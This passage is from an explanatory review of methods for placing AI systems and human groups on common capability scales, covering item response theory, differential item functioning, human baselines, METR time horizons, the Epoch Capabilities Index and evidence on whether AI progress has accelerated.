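where F is the distribution of the answers X, y is the test-taker's level of the trait ξ, and g is the group the test-taker belongs to. Once we know someone's ability, learning whether they are a person or a machine should tell us nothing more about their likely answers.

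A question that breaks this condition shows differential item functioning (DIF), meaning it is harder for one group than for another when both groups have the same overall ability. Examiners look for DIF to catch unfair questions, such as an arithmetic problem that makes sense only to pupils who know the rules of baseball.

DIF can reverse which of two test-takers looks abler. Suppose a test contains picture puzzles and chemistry questions, with these success rates:

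| | Picture puzzle | Chemistry question |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 40% |
| AI system | 50% | 80% |

Whether the AI system or people look more capable depends on the mix of questions. If the test has equal numbers of chemistry questions and puzzles, the AI system scores 65% on average and people score 60%. If it has two puzzles for every chemistry question, the AI system scores 60% and people score 67%.

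A differential item functioning (DIF) analysis can measure the conflict between the two questions, but it can't show which question is fair. People lead by 1.39 logits on the puzzle, and the AI system leads by 1.79 on the chemistry question. If the puzzle is fair, people are abler, and the chemistry question is 3.18 logits too easy for the AI system. If the chemistry question is fair instead, the AI system is abler, and the puzzle is 3.18 logits too hard for it. Both accounts fit the data perfectly. Examiners usually choose between such accounts by using some questions they trust as anchors, or by assuming that most of the test is fair. That is reasonable for two groups of pupils who sit the same mathematics exam, but nobody has a list of questions known to be fair between people and language models.

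Sühr and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to interpret an AI system's score on a human test as a measure of a human trait. This is persuasive for personality questionnaires, because a language model may have nothing that corresponds to extraversion. The argument is weaker for chemistry questions, where an answer is right or wrong whoever gives it. Saying that a model answered more of 200 chemistry questions correctly than chemists did is meaningful even if the model and the chemists share no trait. A shared trait is needed only when someone uses those answers to predict how the model and the chemists would compare on other questions.

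### Do models find hard what people find hard?

Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, compared 18 open-weight language models with human test-takers. They used 549 multiple-choice questions in reading, history and economics from a national survey of American schools, and 504 reading questions from Cambridge tests for learners of English. They correlated the probability that a model gave to each question's correct option with the share of people who had answered that question correctly.

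Agreement was best on the easiest group of Cambridge questions, with correlations from 0.32 to 0.56 depending on the model. Even at 0.56, human success rates account for only about 31% of the variation in a model's confidence. Most other correlations were weaker. In a second analysis, which used difficulties fitted to pupils' answers, some models were *more* confident on the harder fourth-grade history questions. Model size had no clear effect on these correlations, although larger models spread probability over the four options more as people did.

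These results make the models look slightly better than they should, because the researchers adjusted each model's overall confidence using the same human data they tested it on. But the results may understate how much people and models agree about difficulty in general. Each group of questions covers one subject at one level, so the difficulties span a narrow range. Single-digit addition is easier than olympiad problems for models as well as people, and a test that included both kinds of question would produce a higher correlation.

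Difficulty estimates fitted to models' answers also agree poorly with human measures of difficulty. *RIDE* (2025) estimated the difficulty of mathematics problems from 35 models' answers and found a rank correlation of 0.34 with human difficulty ratings. Some of the mismatch may come from errors in the ratings, which are judgements rather than measured success rates. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found little or no positive correlation between model-based and human difficulty on most of its datasets. On MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, most of the correlations were around zero or negative.

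The spacing between questions can differ for people and models even when the order mostly holds. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine language models judge social media comments on a ten-question survey about hate speech, which thousands of people had already used. They fitted one Rasch scale to the models' ratings and compared it with the scale fitted to people's. Eight of the ten questions kept their order. The questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further apart on the models' scale, because a comment had to be far more hateful before the models would rate it as that severe. The study measured judgement rather than ability, but if spacing differed in this way on an ability scale, a one-logit gap would not mean the same thing for people and models.

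DIF can be large even with no people in the data. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared language models' answers to the same questions in English and in other languages. On MGSM, a mathematics benchmark, 48% of the questions showed significant DIF, and the average shift in difficulty was 1.14 logits, or about 200 Elo points. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, the figures were 32% and 1.50 logits. If translation alone changes difficulties that much, there is little reason to assume they stay the same when a person replaces the model.

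### Human groups entered as models

The first attempt to put people on the scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index assumed that they would fit it. For *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, General-Purpose AI Policy Lab collected human scores from published papers, sorted them into tiers, and added each tier to Epoch AI's data as if it were another model.

When the fit included all the benchmarks, the average person had a higher estimated ability than the domain experts. Differential item functioning (DIF) and missing data together caused this. Suppose a common-sense test and a chemistry test are equally hard for AI systems, so both have difficulty 2 and slope 1. Ordinary people take only the common-sense test and score 98%, which gives them an ability of 5.9. Chemists take only the chemistry test and score 80%, which gives them 3.4. A score of 98% on the common-sense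 test gives such a high ability because the test is hard for AI systems.

The group then removed eight of the 38 benchmarks because they are easy for people and were hard for AI systems. Among them were WinoGrande, which had fixed the zero of the original scale, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles. The human tiers now came out in the expected order:

| Human tier | Members | Fitted ability |
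|---|---|---|
| Average human | Crowd workers and other non-specialists | 0.55 |
| Skilled generalist | People with advanced education in another field | 1.54 |
| Domain expert | Specialists, typically at PhD level | 2.54 |
| Committee of domain experts | Experts' pooled results | 2.97 |
| Top performer | Elite performers and best recorded results | 4.53 |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had an ability of 2.54, the same as the domain experts, and GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, had 2.81.

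This order is weak evidence that people and models belong on one scale, because the group got it by removing the benchmarks that contradicted it. In the two-question example, this would mean keeping the chemistry question and dropping the puzzle. Choosing benchmarks this way is fair for comparing people and models on technical and scientific questions, and the group limits its main conclusions to those, but it does not support calling a model "expert level" in general.

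The human data are also thin, with only two to four scores in most tiers. The top-performer tier rests on two scores of 90%, one from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad and the other from the best player on GeoBench. The skilled generalists' score of 40% on the medallist's mathematics problems came from a single computer science student. The gap of about 1.6 units between the top performers and the expert committee is hard to interpret because the scores come from such different people.

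The group tested how much the missing data mattered. They put the removed benchmarks back and, wherever average people scored above 90%, assumed generalists and experts would score 100%. Most of the expert tiers moved back above the average human, whose ability still looked too high. The group thinks missing data probably explains this remaining problem too, since it has hardly any scores for average people on hard benchmarks. More data would probably put the human tiers in the right order, but it would not remove DIF between people and models, so a model's place among those tiers would still depend on the mix of benchmarks.

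A commenter objected that AI systems clearly haven't overtaken the average human or the domain expert, because both are still employable. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab replied that the claim concerns accuracy on closed-ended benchmark questions, which real experts had answered less accurately than the leading models. The reply is fair, but a reader who sees only the words "domain expert" on a chart would probably think the comparison covers more than accuracy on such questions.

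### Four abilities instead of one

In September 2026, the group published a new model with four abilities for each test-taker. Each benchmark has four weights, which determine how much each ability counts toward the score:

score = c + (1 − c) × σ(w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + w₃θ₃ + w₄θ₄ − d)

Here θ₁ to θ₄ are the abilities, w₁ to w₄ their weights, d the difficulty, c the score from guessing and σ the logistic curve. The picture puzzle could depend mostly on one ability and the chemistry question on another, so people could do better on the puzzle and AI systems on the question without contradiction.

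Estimating the extra abilities requires far more data than anyone has collected. Only 6% of the cells in the table of test-takers and benchmarks contain a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores, barely more than the number of abilities to estimate. When the group fitted the model without further assumptions, repeated runs produced different sets of abilities.

The group therefore added two assumptions. The first was that each new release in a family of AI models is probably better than the last, though the data could override this. The second fixed the order of the human tiers, so that a domain expert must be at least as good as a skilled generalist on *every* ability, and a committee at least as good as one of its members. With both assumptions, all ten runs produced the same four abilities.

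The group therefore assumed the human order rather than discovering it. The order is plausible for chemistry but less obvious for abstract puzzles, where it isn't clear why a specialist should do at least as well as an able person from another field. The tiers also changed between the two studies. The olympiad medallist's mathematics score moved from "top performer" to "domain expert", and an 89.8% score on MMLU moved from "domain expert" to "high school top performer".

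Even with both assumptions, the runs disagreed about where people belong. Six runs placed the human tiers in one way and four in another, and both versions described the scores equally well. On the ability for long computer tasks, the human tiers were on average 2.71 units lower in the four runs than in the six. The group's verdicts on the best AI systems, as of the end of August 2026, therefore depend partly on which runs one believes:

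| Ability | Typical benchmarks | Best AI systems in six runs | In the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and other abstract puzzles | Above the average human, below domain experts | Below the average human |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Chemistry, biology, research mathematics | Above every human tier | Nearly the same |
| Agentic capabilities | Long software and office tasks | About level with skilled generalists | Close to passing every tier |
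| Older question answering | Reading and general knowledge | Below people, but no recent system tested | Below people by more |

AI's lead in science looks secure, since it hardly changes between runs and also appears in the raw scores. On WMDP Chemistry, a test of hazardous knowledge, the best model scored 81% and domain experts scored 43%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the best model scored 95% and experts scored 81%. But the fit also puts every AI model since 2023 above the human tiers on this ability. The group attributes that to the benchmarks' emphasis on broad recall, which suits a language model better than a specialist in one branch of a subject.

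The human lead over AI in older question answering is weak evidence about current systems, because the benchmarks that best define this ability have no results for models released after mid-2024.

The four-ability model predicted left-out scores far more accurately than a single-ability fit, by a margin about 30 times its standard error. Some of that improvement must come from differences among the AI models, but it is still good evidence that a single number leaves out a lot. The disagreement between runs is equally good evidence that there are too few human scores to replace that number with four reliable ones.

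### The quality of human baselines

A human baseline is the measured score of a defined group of people on the tasks given to AI systems. In practice, the group is often left undefined. Wei, Paskov and colleagues examined the problem in *Human baselines in model evaluations need rigor and transparency* (2025). According to Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), the problems documented in the 2025 paper include small samples of easily recruited people, different questions for people and for models, and no estimate of uncertainty. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab reports that the 2025 paper concluded that existing baselines are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support firm comparisons between people and AI systems.

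The Policy Lab's data include two expert scores for GPQA Diamond, 81.2% from the people who checked the benchmark's questions and 69.7% from PhD-level experts whom OpenAI recruited. A model that scored 75% would be above or below "expert level" depending on which experts it was compared with.

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much test conditions can matter for questions about images. It first reviewed 101 papers that introduced benchmarks of this kind. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one mentioned a time limit for the people tested.

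They then tested 153 people on 960 questions from ten benchmarks. The main study reduced each question to two answer options. In some trials, participants saw the image for 80 milliseconds, and in others they could look for as long as they liked. The question appeared either before or after the image.

| Viewing time | Question appears | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | After the image | 66.9% |
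| 80 milliseconds | Before the image | 68.7% |
| Unlimited | After the image | 75.8% |
| Unlimited | Before the image | 81.0% |

On one benchmark, human accuracy varied by 24 percentage points between conditions. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat the people in the first row and only six beat those in the last. If we correct for guessing and treat all the questions as equally hard, the difference between the first and last rows is about 1.2 logits, or 200 Elo points. On a fitted scale, that would look like a large difference in ability, although it comes entirely from the test conditions.

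No sensible benchmark would use an 80-millisecond glimpse for a general human baseline. The 5.2-point gap between the last two rows better shows the effect of an ordinary choice that a benchmark's designers might not think to report. Some published scores were also well outside the range that Kang and colleagues found. For V*, which asks about small details in large images, the published human accuracy is 98.95%, while their participants reached at most 60.6%. This may be partly because small details are impossible to see on a fixed-size display without zooming in.

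Kang and colleagues recommend showing people the question first and giving them unlimited time, since AI models receive the question and the image together. They present this as a standard reference, not the best that people can do. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI systems' chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people took part in the human baseline, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them, what resources they had, and how their test differed from the AI system's, or to explain why there was no baseline.

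### Levels anchored in the world's population

One benchmark's experts might be students and another's might be professors, and better documentation would not make those baselines comparable. Some researchers therefore want to anchor capability scales in the world population.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) laid the groundwork with ADeLe, a method that rates how much each question demands on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above, with a written description and sample questions for each level. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to assign levels to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of questions, its levels agreed well with a consensus of five people (average correlation 0.86).

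A model's ability on one scale is measured using the questions that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other. The model's success rate on these questions is plotted against the level they demand, and a logistic curve is fitted. The ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, this gave 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences. A single demand can make a question too hard for a model. For example, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the question demands 4 on the second scale, where the model's ability is only 2.

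This ability does not depend on any other AI model. In an ordinary IRT fit, adding new models can change everyone's estimates, but ADeLe's written descriptions fix the levels in advance. ADeLe also handles the conflict between the picture puzzle and the chemistry question more naturally than a single difficulty score can, because the two questions have different demands.

A rule of thumb places people on the scale. It assumes that about one person in 10^(l−1) can answer a question at level l, so one in 10 can at level 2, one in 100 at level 3 and one in 1,000 at level 4. The rule started with knowledge, where the levels correspond roughly to stages of education from elementary school to graduate study. Zhou and colleagues extended it to the other scales but did not test it on people.

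By this rule, the Llama model's 4.3 means that it answers about half of the science questions that only one person in 2,000 could answer. The model does not necessarily rank with the top one in 2,000 people, because the person who can answer a question about stellar spectra probably can't answer one about enzymes. A model that answers half of both kinds may know more science than almost any individual but less about enzymes than a biochemist does.

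Romero and colleagues tried to replace the rule of thumb with data. They collected questions with known human success rates from five sources:

- PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds.
- TIMSS, an international mathematics and science test for younger pupils.
- ICAR, a set of free reasoning tests with a large online sample.
- UK Biobank, a health study of British adults aged 40 to 69.
- ReliabilityBench, a set of questions answered by 189 people in Britain and the United States.

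None of these groups represents the world. The researchers therefore gave language models each question, its success rate and a description of the people tested, and asked what share of the world's population would answer correctly. In one PISA question, pupils had to calculate a man's walking speed from the length of his steps, and 19% succeeded. The language model had to adjust that figure to account for groups such as older people who have forgotten their algebra and people who never went to school.

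No one has tested a random sample of humanity, so the researchers checked the method on a smaller problem. They gave language models the success rate of a subgroup, such as women or younger people, and asked them to estimate the rate in the full sample. On ICAR, the models' average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 for the unadjusted subgroup rate. On TIMSS, their average error was 12 to 16 points. The adjustment seems to have made the TIMSS estimates worse, since the models' estimates had correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 with the true rates, compared with about 0.83 for the unadjusted rates.

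Extrapolating to the world's population is harder than either check. In the checks, the subgroup was part of the full sample, so the two rates had to be at least partly related. The researchers also found that errors grew with cultural distance, and warn that language models may treat Western schooling as the norm.

*Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews evidence that language models can put questions in roughly the right order of difficulty and still get the absolute difficulties badly wrong. Ten language models systematically underestimated the difficulty of a Brazilian national exam with 1,031 questions. Romero and colleagues gave their models an easier task, because the models started from a real success rate. But if the same bias remained, and a model estimated that 3% of people could answer a question that only 1% can, the question's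 level would be about half a step too low.

With the estimated world success rates, Romero and colleagues calculated how quickly each scale gets harder for people. If each step up divides the share of people who succeed by a base B, the rule of thumb implies that B is 10 on every scale. Their estimates differ widely:

| Scale | Estimated base B | Fall in the share who succeed over two steps |
|---|---|---|
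| Volume (how long the task takes) | 32 | About 1,000-fold |
| Attention | 17 | About 290-fold |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | About 45-fold |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | About 26-fold |
| Comprehension and expression | About 1 | Almost none |

If the knowledge base is right, the Llama model's 4.3 corresponds to questions that about one person in 200 could answer, instead of one in 2,000. The recalibration changes the comparison with people by a factor of nine, even though the model's answers are the same.

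A base near 1 is a more serious problem than a base of 5 or 32, because a question's comprehension level then barely predicts how many people can answer it. A model's level on that scale therefore can't be translated into a share of the population. Romero and colleagues suggest moving some of the existing levels down and writing harder questions for the top ones. On the scale for understanding other people's minds, the fitted line even sloped the wrong way, which they attribute to a lack of examples at the higher levels.

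The world population is also an odd standard for some comparisons because it includes babies and people with dementia. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that AI systems may reach "human level" more easily against that population than against healthy, educated adults. They reply that the population only defines the unit, as the size of the Earth once defined the metre, and that researchers can measure any group in that unit. But researchers would still have to test a good sample of working chemists to place them on the scale.

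## Forecasting with ratings, indexes and human task times

A trend line can forecast AI progress only if a unit of the scale means the same thing along the whole line. The scale must also extend high enough to measure future systems, and its levels must correspond to something people care about, such as the ability to do a month of a programmer's work.

Elo-type ratings do fairly well on the first two. Within one pool, their units are roughly stable, they drift little compared with recent AI progress, and they have no ceiling.

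Ratings are a sound basis for forecasting when AI will beat the best human at a contest, provided the protocol stays fixed, but most other questions require a second scale as well. Reported Codeforces ratings for AI rose from 1578 to 3455 in under two years, and at that pace they would reach about 4400 a year later. Under the Elo formula, a system rated 4400 would have a 90% chance of finishing ahead of a person rated 4009, the rating of the best user in late 2024. The formula cannot predict whether the same system could run a software project, and more contest results would not help.

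### Working time as difficulty

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a unit that is directly connected to useful work. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured in a human expert's working time, at which the system should succeed half the time. The time horizon doesn't include the AI system's own working time, which is usually several times shorter.

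The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and software can score the results. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For the rest it relies on estimates. An AI system then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where P is the chance of success, t the human time for the task, h the system's time horizon and β how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

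This is an item response model in which ability is the logarithm of h and difficulty is the logarithm of t. Ordinary item response models estimate difficulty from the test-takers' answers, while METR bases it on how long humans take. The slope varies by AI system rather than by task. METR fits each system separately, so adding a new one does not change the estimates for the others, whereas in the ECI it can.

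If a system has a horizon of 8 hours and a β of 0.5, it should succeed 82% of the time on a one-hour task, which is three doublings shorter, and 38% of the time on a 16-hour task. Its 80% horizon is about 70 minutes. The same formula gives a 99% horizon of 49 seconds, but the curve isn't reliable that far out. METR does not report 99% horizons because they would require many very short tasks, and a few broken ones could change the result.

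Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reach 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, up from about one hour in March 2025. At that pace, the horizon would reach a working month of 167 hours around September 2027.

### How firm the hours are

Human working time captures only part of what makes a task hard for an AI system. METR reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on each of these tasks, six attempts would have produced all successes or all failures on only about 3% of them. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a user who retries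 a failed two-hour task will soon succeed.

The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis with that uncertainty included. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. This is as expected, because multiplying every horizon by the same factor shifts the trend line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. If horizons double every 3.6 months, an error of a factor of 2.3 would shift the date of reaching a given horizon by a little over four months.

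The slope of the trend would change if the error grew with task length, for example because METR had hired more skilled people for the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

A doubling of the time horizon may also represent different amounts of progress at different points on the scale. METR's model assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take to do it. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used item response theory to estimate difficulty from the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, then compared it with human time. Difficulty rose as METR assumes over most of the range, but it barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

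Long horizons have been harder to measure. In its January 2026 update, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. In February, it estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. The harder tasks that Kinniment and colleagues used address this problem, but they also make it risky to combine the new figures with the old ones in a single trend. A 12-hour horizon in February, doubling every 3.6 months, would have grown to nearly 70 hours by late November, but the reported maximum is 27 hours. The February estimate may have been too high, or the new tasks may give lower horizons for the same ability.

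METR's task times also come from self-contained tasks with clear instructions, done by people who have little prior context, like a new hire. AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and when people judged the whole result instead of a program checking it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with data that OpenAI and Google had published on their internal work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

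A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If real work followed the same trend at a fixed distance, it would lag by around a year and a half, and a forecaster could add that delay. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolated trend. The companies define tasks and success differently from METR, so the size of the factor is debatable, but the gap is still a good reason not to read "27 hours" as three days of an employee's job.

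### Human time from AI results

Timing people becomes more expensive as tasks grow to days and weeks. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tried to avoid most of that work by inferring human times from AI results. They gathered models' successes and failures from several benchmarks and fitted a two-parameter IRT model, which assigns each task a difficulty b without any information about people. For METR's 170 tasks, they also had human times. There, the logarithm of human time rose roughly in a straight line with difficulty:

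log(human time) = slope × b + intercept

The line explained 81% of the variation. Each extra unit of difficulty multiplied human time by 2.26, so a task three units harder than a ten-minute one should take a person nearly two hours.

Liu and colleagues then applied the line to tasks outside METR's set. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity contest problems, 92.3% of the predictions fell between half and twice the recorded human time. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, which estimated the times from the task descriptions, consistently overestimated them. On SWE-bench Verified, the predictions increased across the four time bands, from under 15 minutes to over 4 hours.

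This is a strong result for a method that uses no information about a task's content. However, the method explained only 45% of the variation in how long people took on Cybench tasks, so it is weaker at predicting which ones take longest. Cybench also measures human time differently from METR. It uses the time of the first of all the competing teams to solve a task, while METR averages the times of the professionals who succeed.

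Liu and colleagues left out the Cybench tasks that no model had solved, because IRT can't estimate their difficulty reliably, but those are the tasks a forecast is about. Also, if Fithian's flat stretch is real, AI results contain almost no information about whether a task takes a person 3 minutes or 20, so no conversion line can recover the human task time from them.

The BRIDGE horizons double about every six months, and for the best models of 2025 they were between about 1.4 and 2.5 hours. Liu and colleagues present this trend as independent support for METR's, which at the time showed a doubling roughly every seven months. It is only partly independent, because the data include METR's tasks and METR's human times set the conversion. *WeirdML Time Horizons* provides a more independent check, using a different benchmark and human times estimated by language models. It finds a doubling about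 every five months. Its absolute horizons depend on those estimates, but errors in the estimates would distort the doubling time only if they varied with task length.

### A straight line and an exponential

The Epoch Capabilities Index contains no human times, yet it tracks METR's horizons closely. Ho and colleagues fitted a conversion on about 60% of the models that had both numbers and checked it on the others. It explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. GPQA Diamond alone explained 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. The conversion is

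horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

where C is capability on the paper's original scale. GPT-4, at 1.60, comes out at about 4 minutes. OpenAI's o1, at 2.28, comes out at 46 minutes, and GPT-5, at 2.65, at 3 hours, somewhat above METR's measurement.

Doubling the horizon takes 0.19 units of C, or about 4.5 points on the published index. Epoch AI put it at about five points when it launched the ECI. Starting from GPT-5, the formula gives:

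| ECI | Horizon |
|---|---|
| 150 | 3 hours |
| 154.5 | 6 hours |
| 159 | 12 hours |
| 163.5 | 24 hours |

A steady rise in the left column corresponds to a rapidly accelerating rise in the right column. The same progress therefore appears as nearly a straight line on a chart of the ECI and as a curve that steepens rapidly on a chart of horizons in hours. Elo ratings and Bradley-Terry strengths are related in the same way.

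Whether to measure capability in hours or in doublings is partly a matter of choice, but using hours has odd consequences. The time horizon rose from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. That is an increase of about 1.3 doublings, but measured in hours it is a bigger advance than all earlier AI progress combined.

The exponential growth in the length of tasks AI can complete may also come from how human working time increases with difficulty. A child can answer a multiplication question in seconds but might need years to learn enough to solve a doctoral exam question. If human working time grows exponentially as tasks get harder, steady gains in ability will produce exponential gains in hours, for people as well as machines. Hours are still a reasonable unit for someone interested in paid labour, since employers pay for it by the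 hour.

The close fit between the index and the horizon is weaker evidence than it looks. Both rise with almost every new generation of models, and any two quantities that do this will correlate. Ho and colleagues also chose the held-out models at random, so for most of them the fitted group included models of similar age.

An exponential conversion also magnifies small errors. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models gain 0.55 units a year, with an interval from 0.45 to 0.67. They projected a capability of about 4.4 by October 2028 and a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Over three years, the uncertainty in the yearly gain alone produces an elevenfold range in hours, which is about as wide as the interval for the horizon. That interval therefore seems to leave out any error in the conversion formula. The 17-week estimate is also doubtful, because putting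 4.4 into the formula gives about 1,900 hours, which is 11 weeks around the clock or 48 weeks of 40 hours.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

The best score on the ECI rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI. METR's time horizons show a 40% acceleration from October 2024. If 4.5 ECI points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, the two ECI rates imply a doubling every 6.7 months and every 3.6 months, which closely match METR's older and newer doubling times. A forecaster has to decide which of the two rates to extend.

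The usual explanation is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1, in September 2024. Alternatively, the benchmarks may have changed at about the same time and made steady progress look faster.

One argument is that as the best models finished with METR's short tasks and moved on to the long ones, their scores, and so their time horizons, could have started to climb faster without any change in the pace of underlying progress. METR's easiest tasks are single steps, while the harder ones chain many steps together. If a model's success rate on a single step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on a task of ten such steps rises from 35% to 60%, a gain of 25 percentage points instead of 5. Every system attempts the whole set, so its horizon depends closely on its total score, and each extra 6 percentage points roughly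 doubles the horizon.

The ECI should be less vulnerable, because it gives each benchmark its own slope. If a new benchmark separates models more sharply, a steeper slope accounts for the larger jump in scores. But the fitting procedure penalizes extreme slopes, which makes the fitted slopes less extreme. Suppose a benchmark's true slope is 2 and a model family goes from 27% to 73% on it. The true gain is one unit of capability. If the penalty lowers the slope to 1.5, the same scores imply a gain of 1.33.

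The data show some sign of this. On average, benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, and about twice as steep in a fit without the penalty. If the true ratio were two, the penalty would exaggerate recent progress by about a third relative to earlier progress. By this crude estimate, the penalty would account for less than half of the reported acceleration.

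The newer benchmarks also concentrate on mathematics, coding and multi-step problems, which suit reasoning models. Adding them may have shifted "general capability" towards what those models do best. The mix of benchmarks can change which model ranks first. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 an ECI of 164, but on the software benchmarks alone, Fable leads 167 to 164. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suspects that a similar difference in benchmarks explains why Anthropic's internal version of the index has moved differently from Epoch's.

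The best evidence for a real acceleration is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It compared eight kinds of curve on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It repeatedly fitted each curve to the earlier data and used it to predict the next six months. On the first three measures, two separate straight lines did best overall, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the test is stronger evidence for a speed-up than for any particular future rate.

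WeirdML showed no acceleration, as the benchmark explanation would predict for a single, unchanged set of tasks. Epoch AI offers a different reason: recent training has not focused on working within WeirdML's limits of five attempts and no outside tools. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real break in the trend would be hard to see.

The timing doesn't provide much evidence for either side. Epoch dates the break in the ECI to April 2024, five months before o1, but both break dates and the method for finding breaks are imprecise. Ho and colleagues' detector had an average false positive rate of 38% on simulated data with no acceleration. On the real data, it found a 1.95-fold increase, just short of the twofold threshold they had set for detection.

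Fithian's flat stretch is some evidence against the benchmark explanation for METR's trend. By the formula above, the best models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 and o1, and adding minutes in that range took little extra ability. Growth since then has been in a range where each doubling requires more ability. Correcting for this would make progress before o1 look slower and increase the contrast with later years.

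An acceleration in mathematics and coding seems likely, but a general one is unproven. Epoch AI largely agrees, because all three measures that show acceleration concentrate on subjects where software can check the answers, which lets developers train models on those subjects directly.

A decisive test of the apparent acceleration in AI capability would run models from 2022 to 2026 on one fixed set of tasks, from trivial to very hard, with the same tools and number of attempts. The older models would fail nearly all the hard tasks, but evaluators could measure their low success rates by running each model thousands of times. A rise from 1 success in 1,000 to 1 in 100 is about the same increase in log-odds as a rise from 9% to 50%. If the acceleration also appeared on tasks written before 2024, newer benchmarks could not be its cause. Including tasks from law or design would show whether it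 extends beyond code and mathematics.

The pace may have changed again since. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check this conclusion properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

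### When AI passes each human tier

The date when AI is forecast to reach a human level is uncertain because both the AI trend and the human level are uncertain. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab has calculated such dates from both of its fits of people and models. In the single-scale fit, the trend in the best AI systems is projected to reach the "top performer" tier in October 2027.

That tier rests on two human scores of 90%. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with an ability 1.72 units below the tier, so a crossing in October 2027 implies progress of about 0.8 units a year. If both human scores had been 95%, on a benchmark with a slope of 1, the tier would be 0.75 units higher, and at the same rate of AI progress the crossing would come about eleven months later.

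The forecast dates differ across the four abilities. In six of the group's ten runs, the best AI systems reach the level of domain experts in fluid intelligence by spring 2027 and that of top performers by mid-2028. On long computer tasks, they pass the committee of experts by mid-2027. In science, they passed every human tier some time ago. Even in those six runs, some of the 95% intervals extend into the 2030s. The other four runs place the human tiers differently, which moves the dates by a few months or by years, depending on the ability and the tier.

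The October 2027 date looks more precise mainly because the single-scale fit cannot represent this disagreement. Its "top performer" is an average over abilities in which people and machines have very different strengths. A forecast for a particular kind of work should use the human results closest to that work, even if the interval is very wide.

### Checking forecasts against later results

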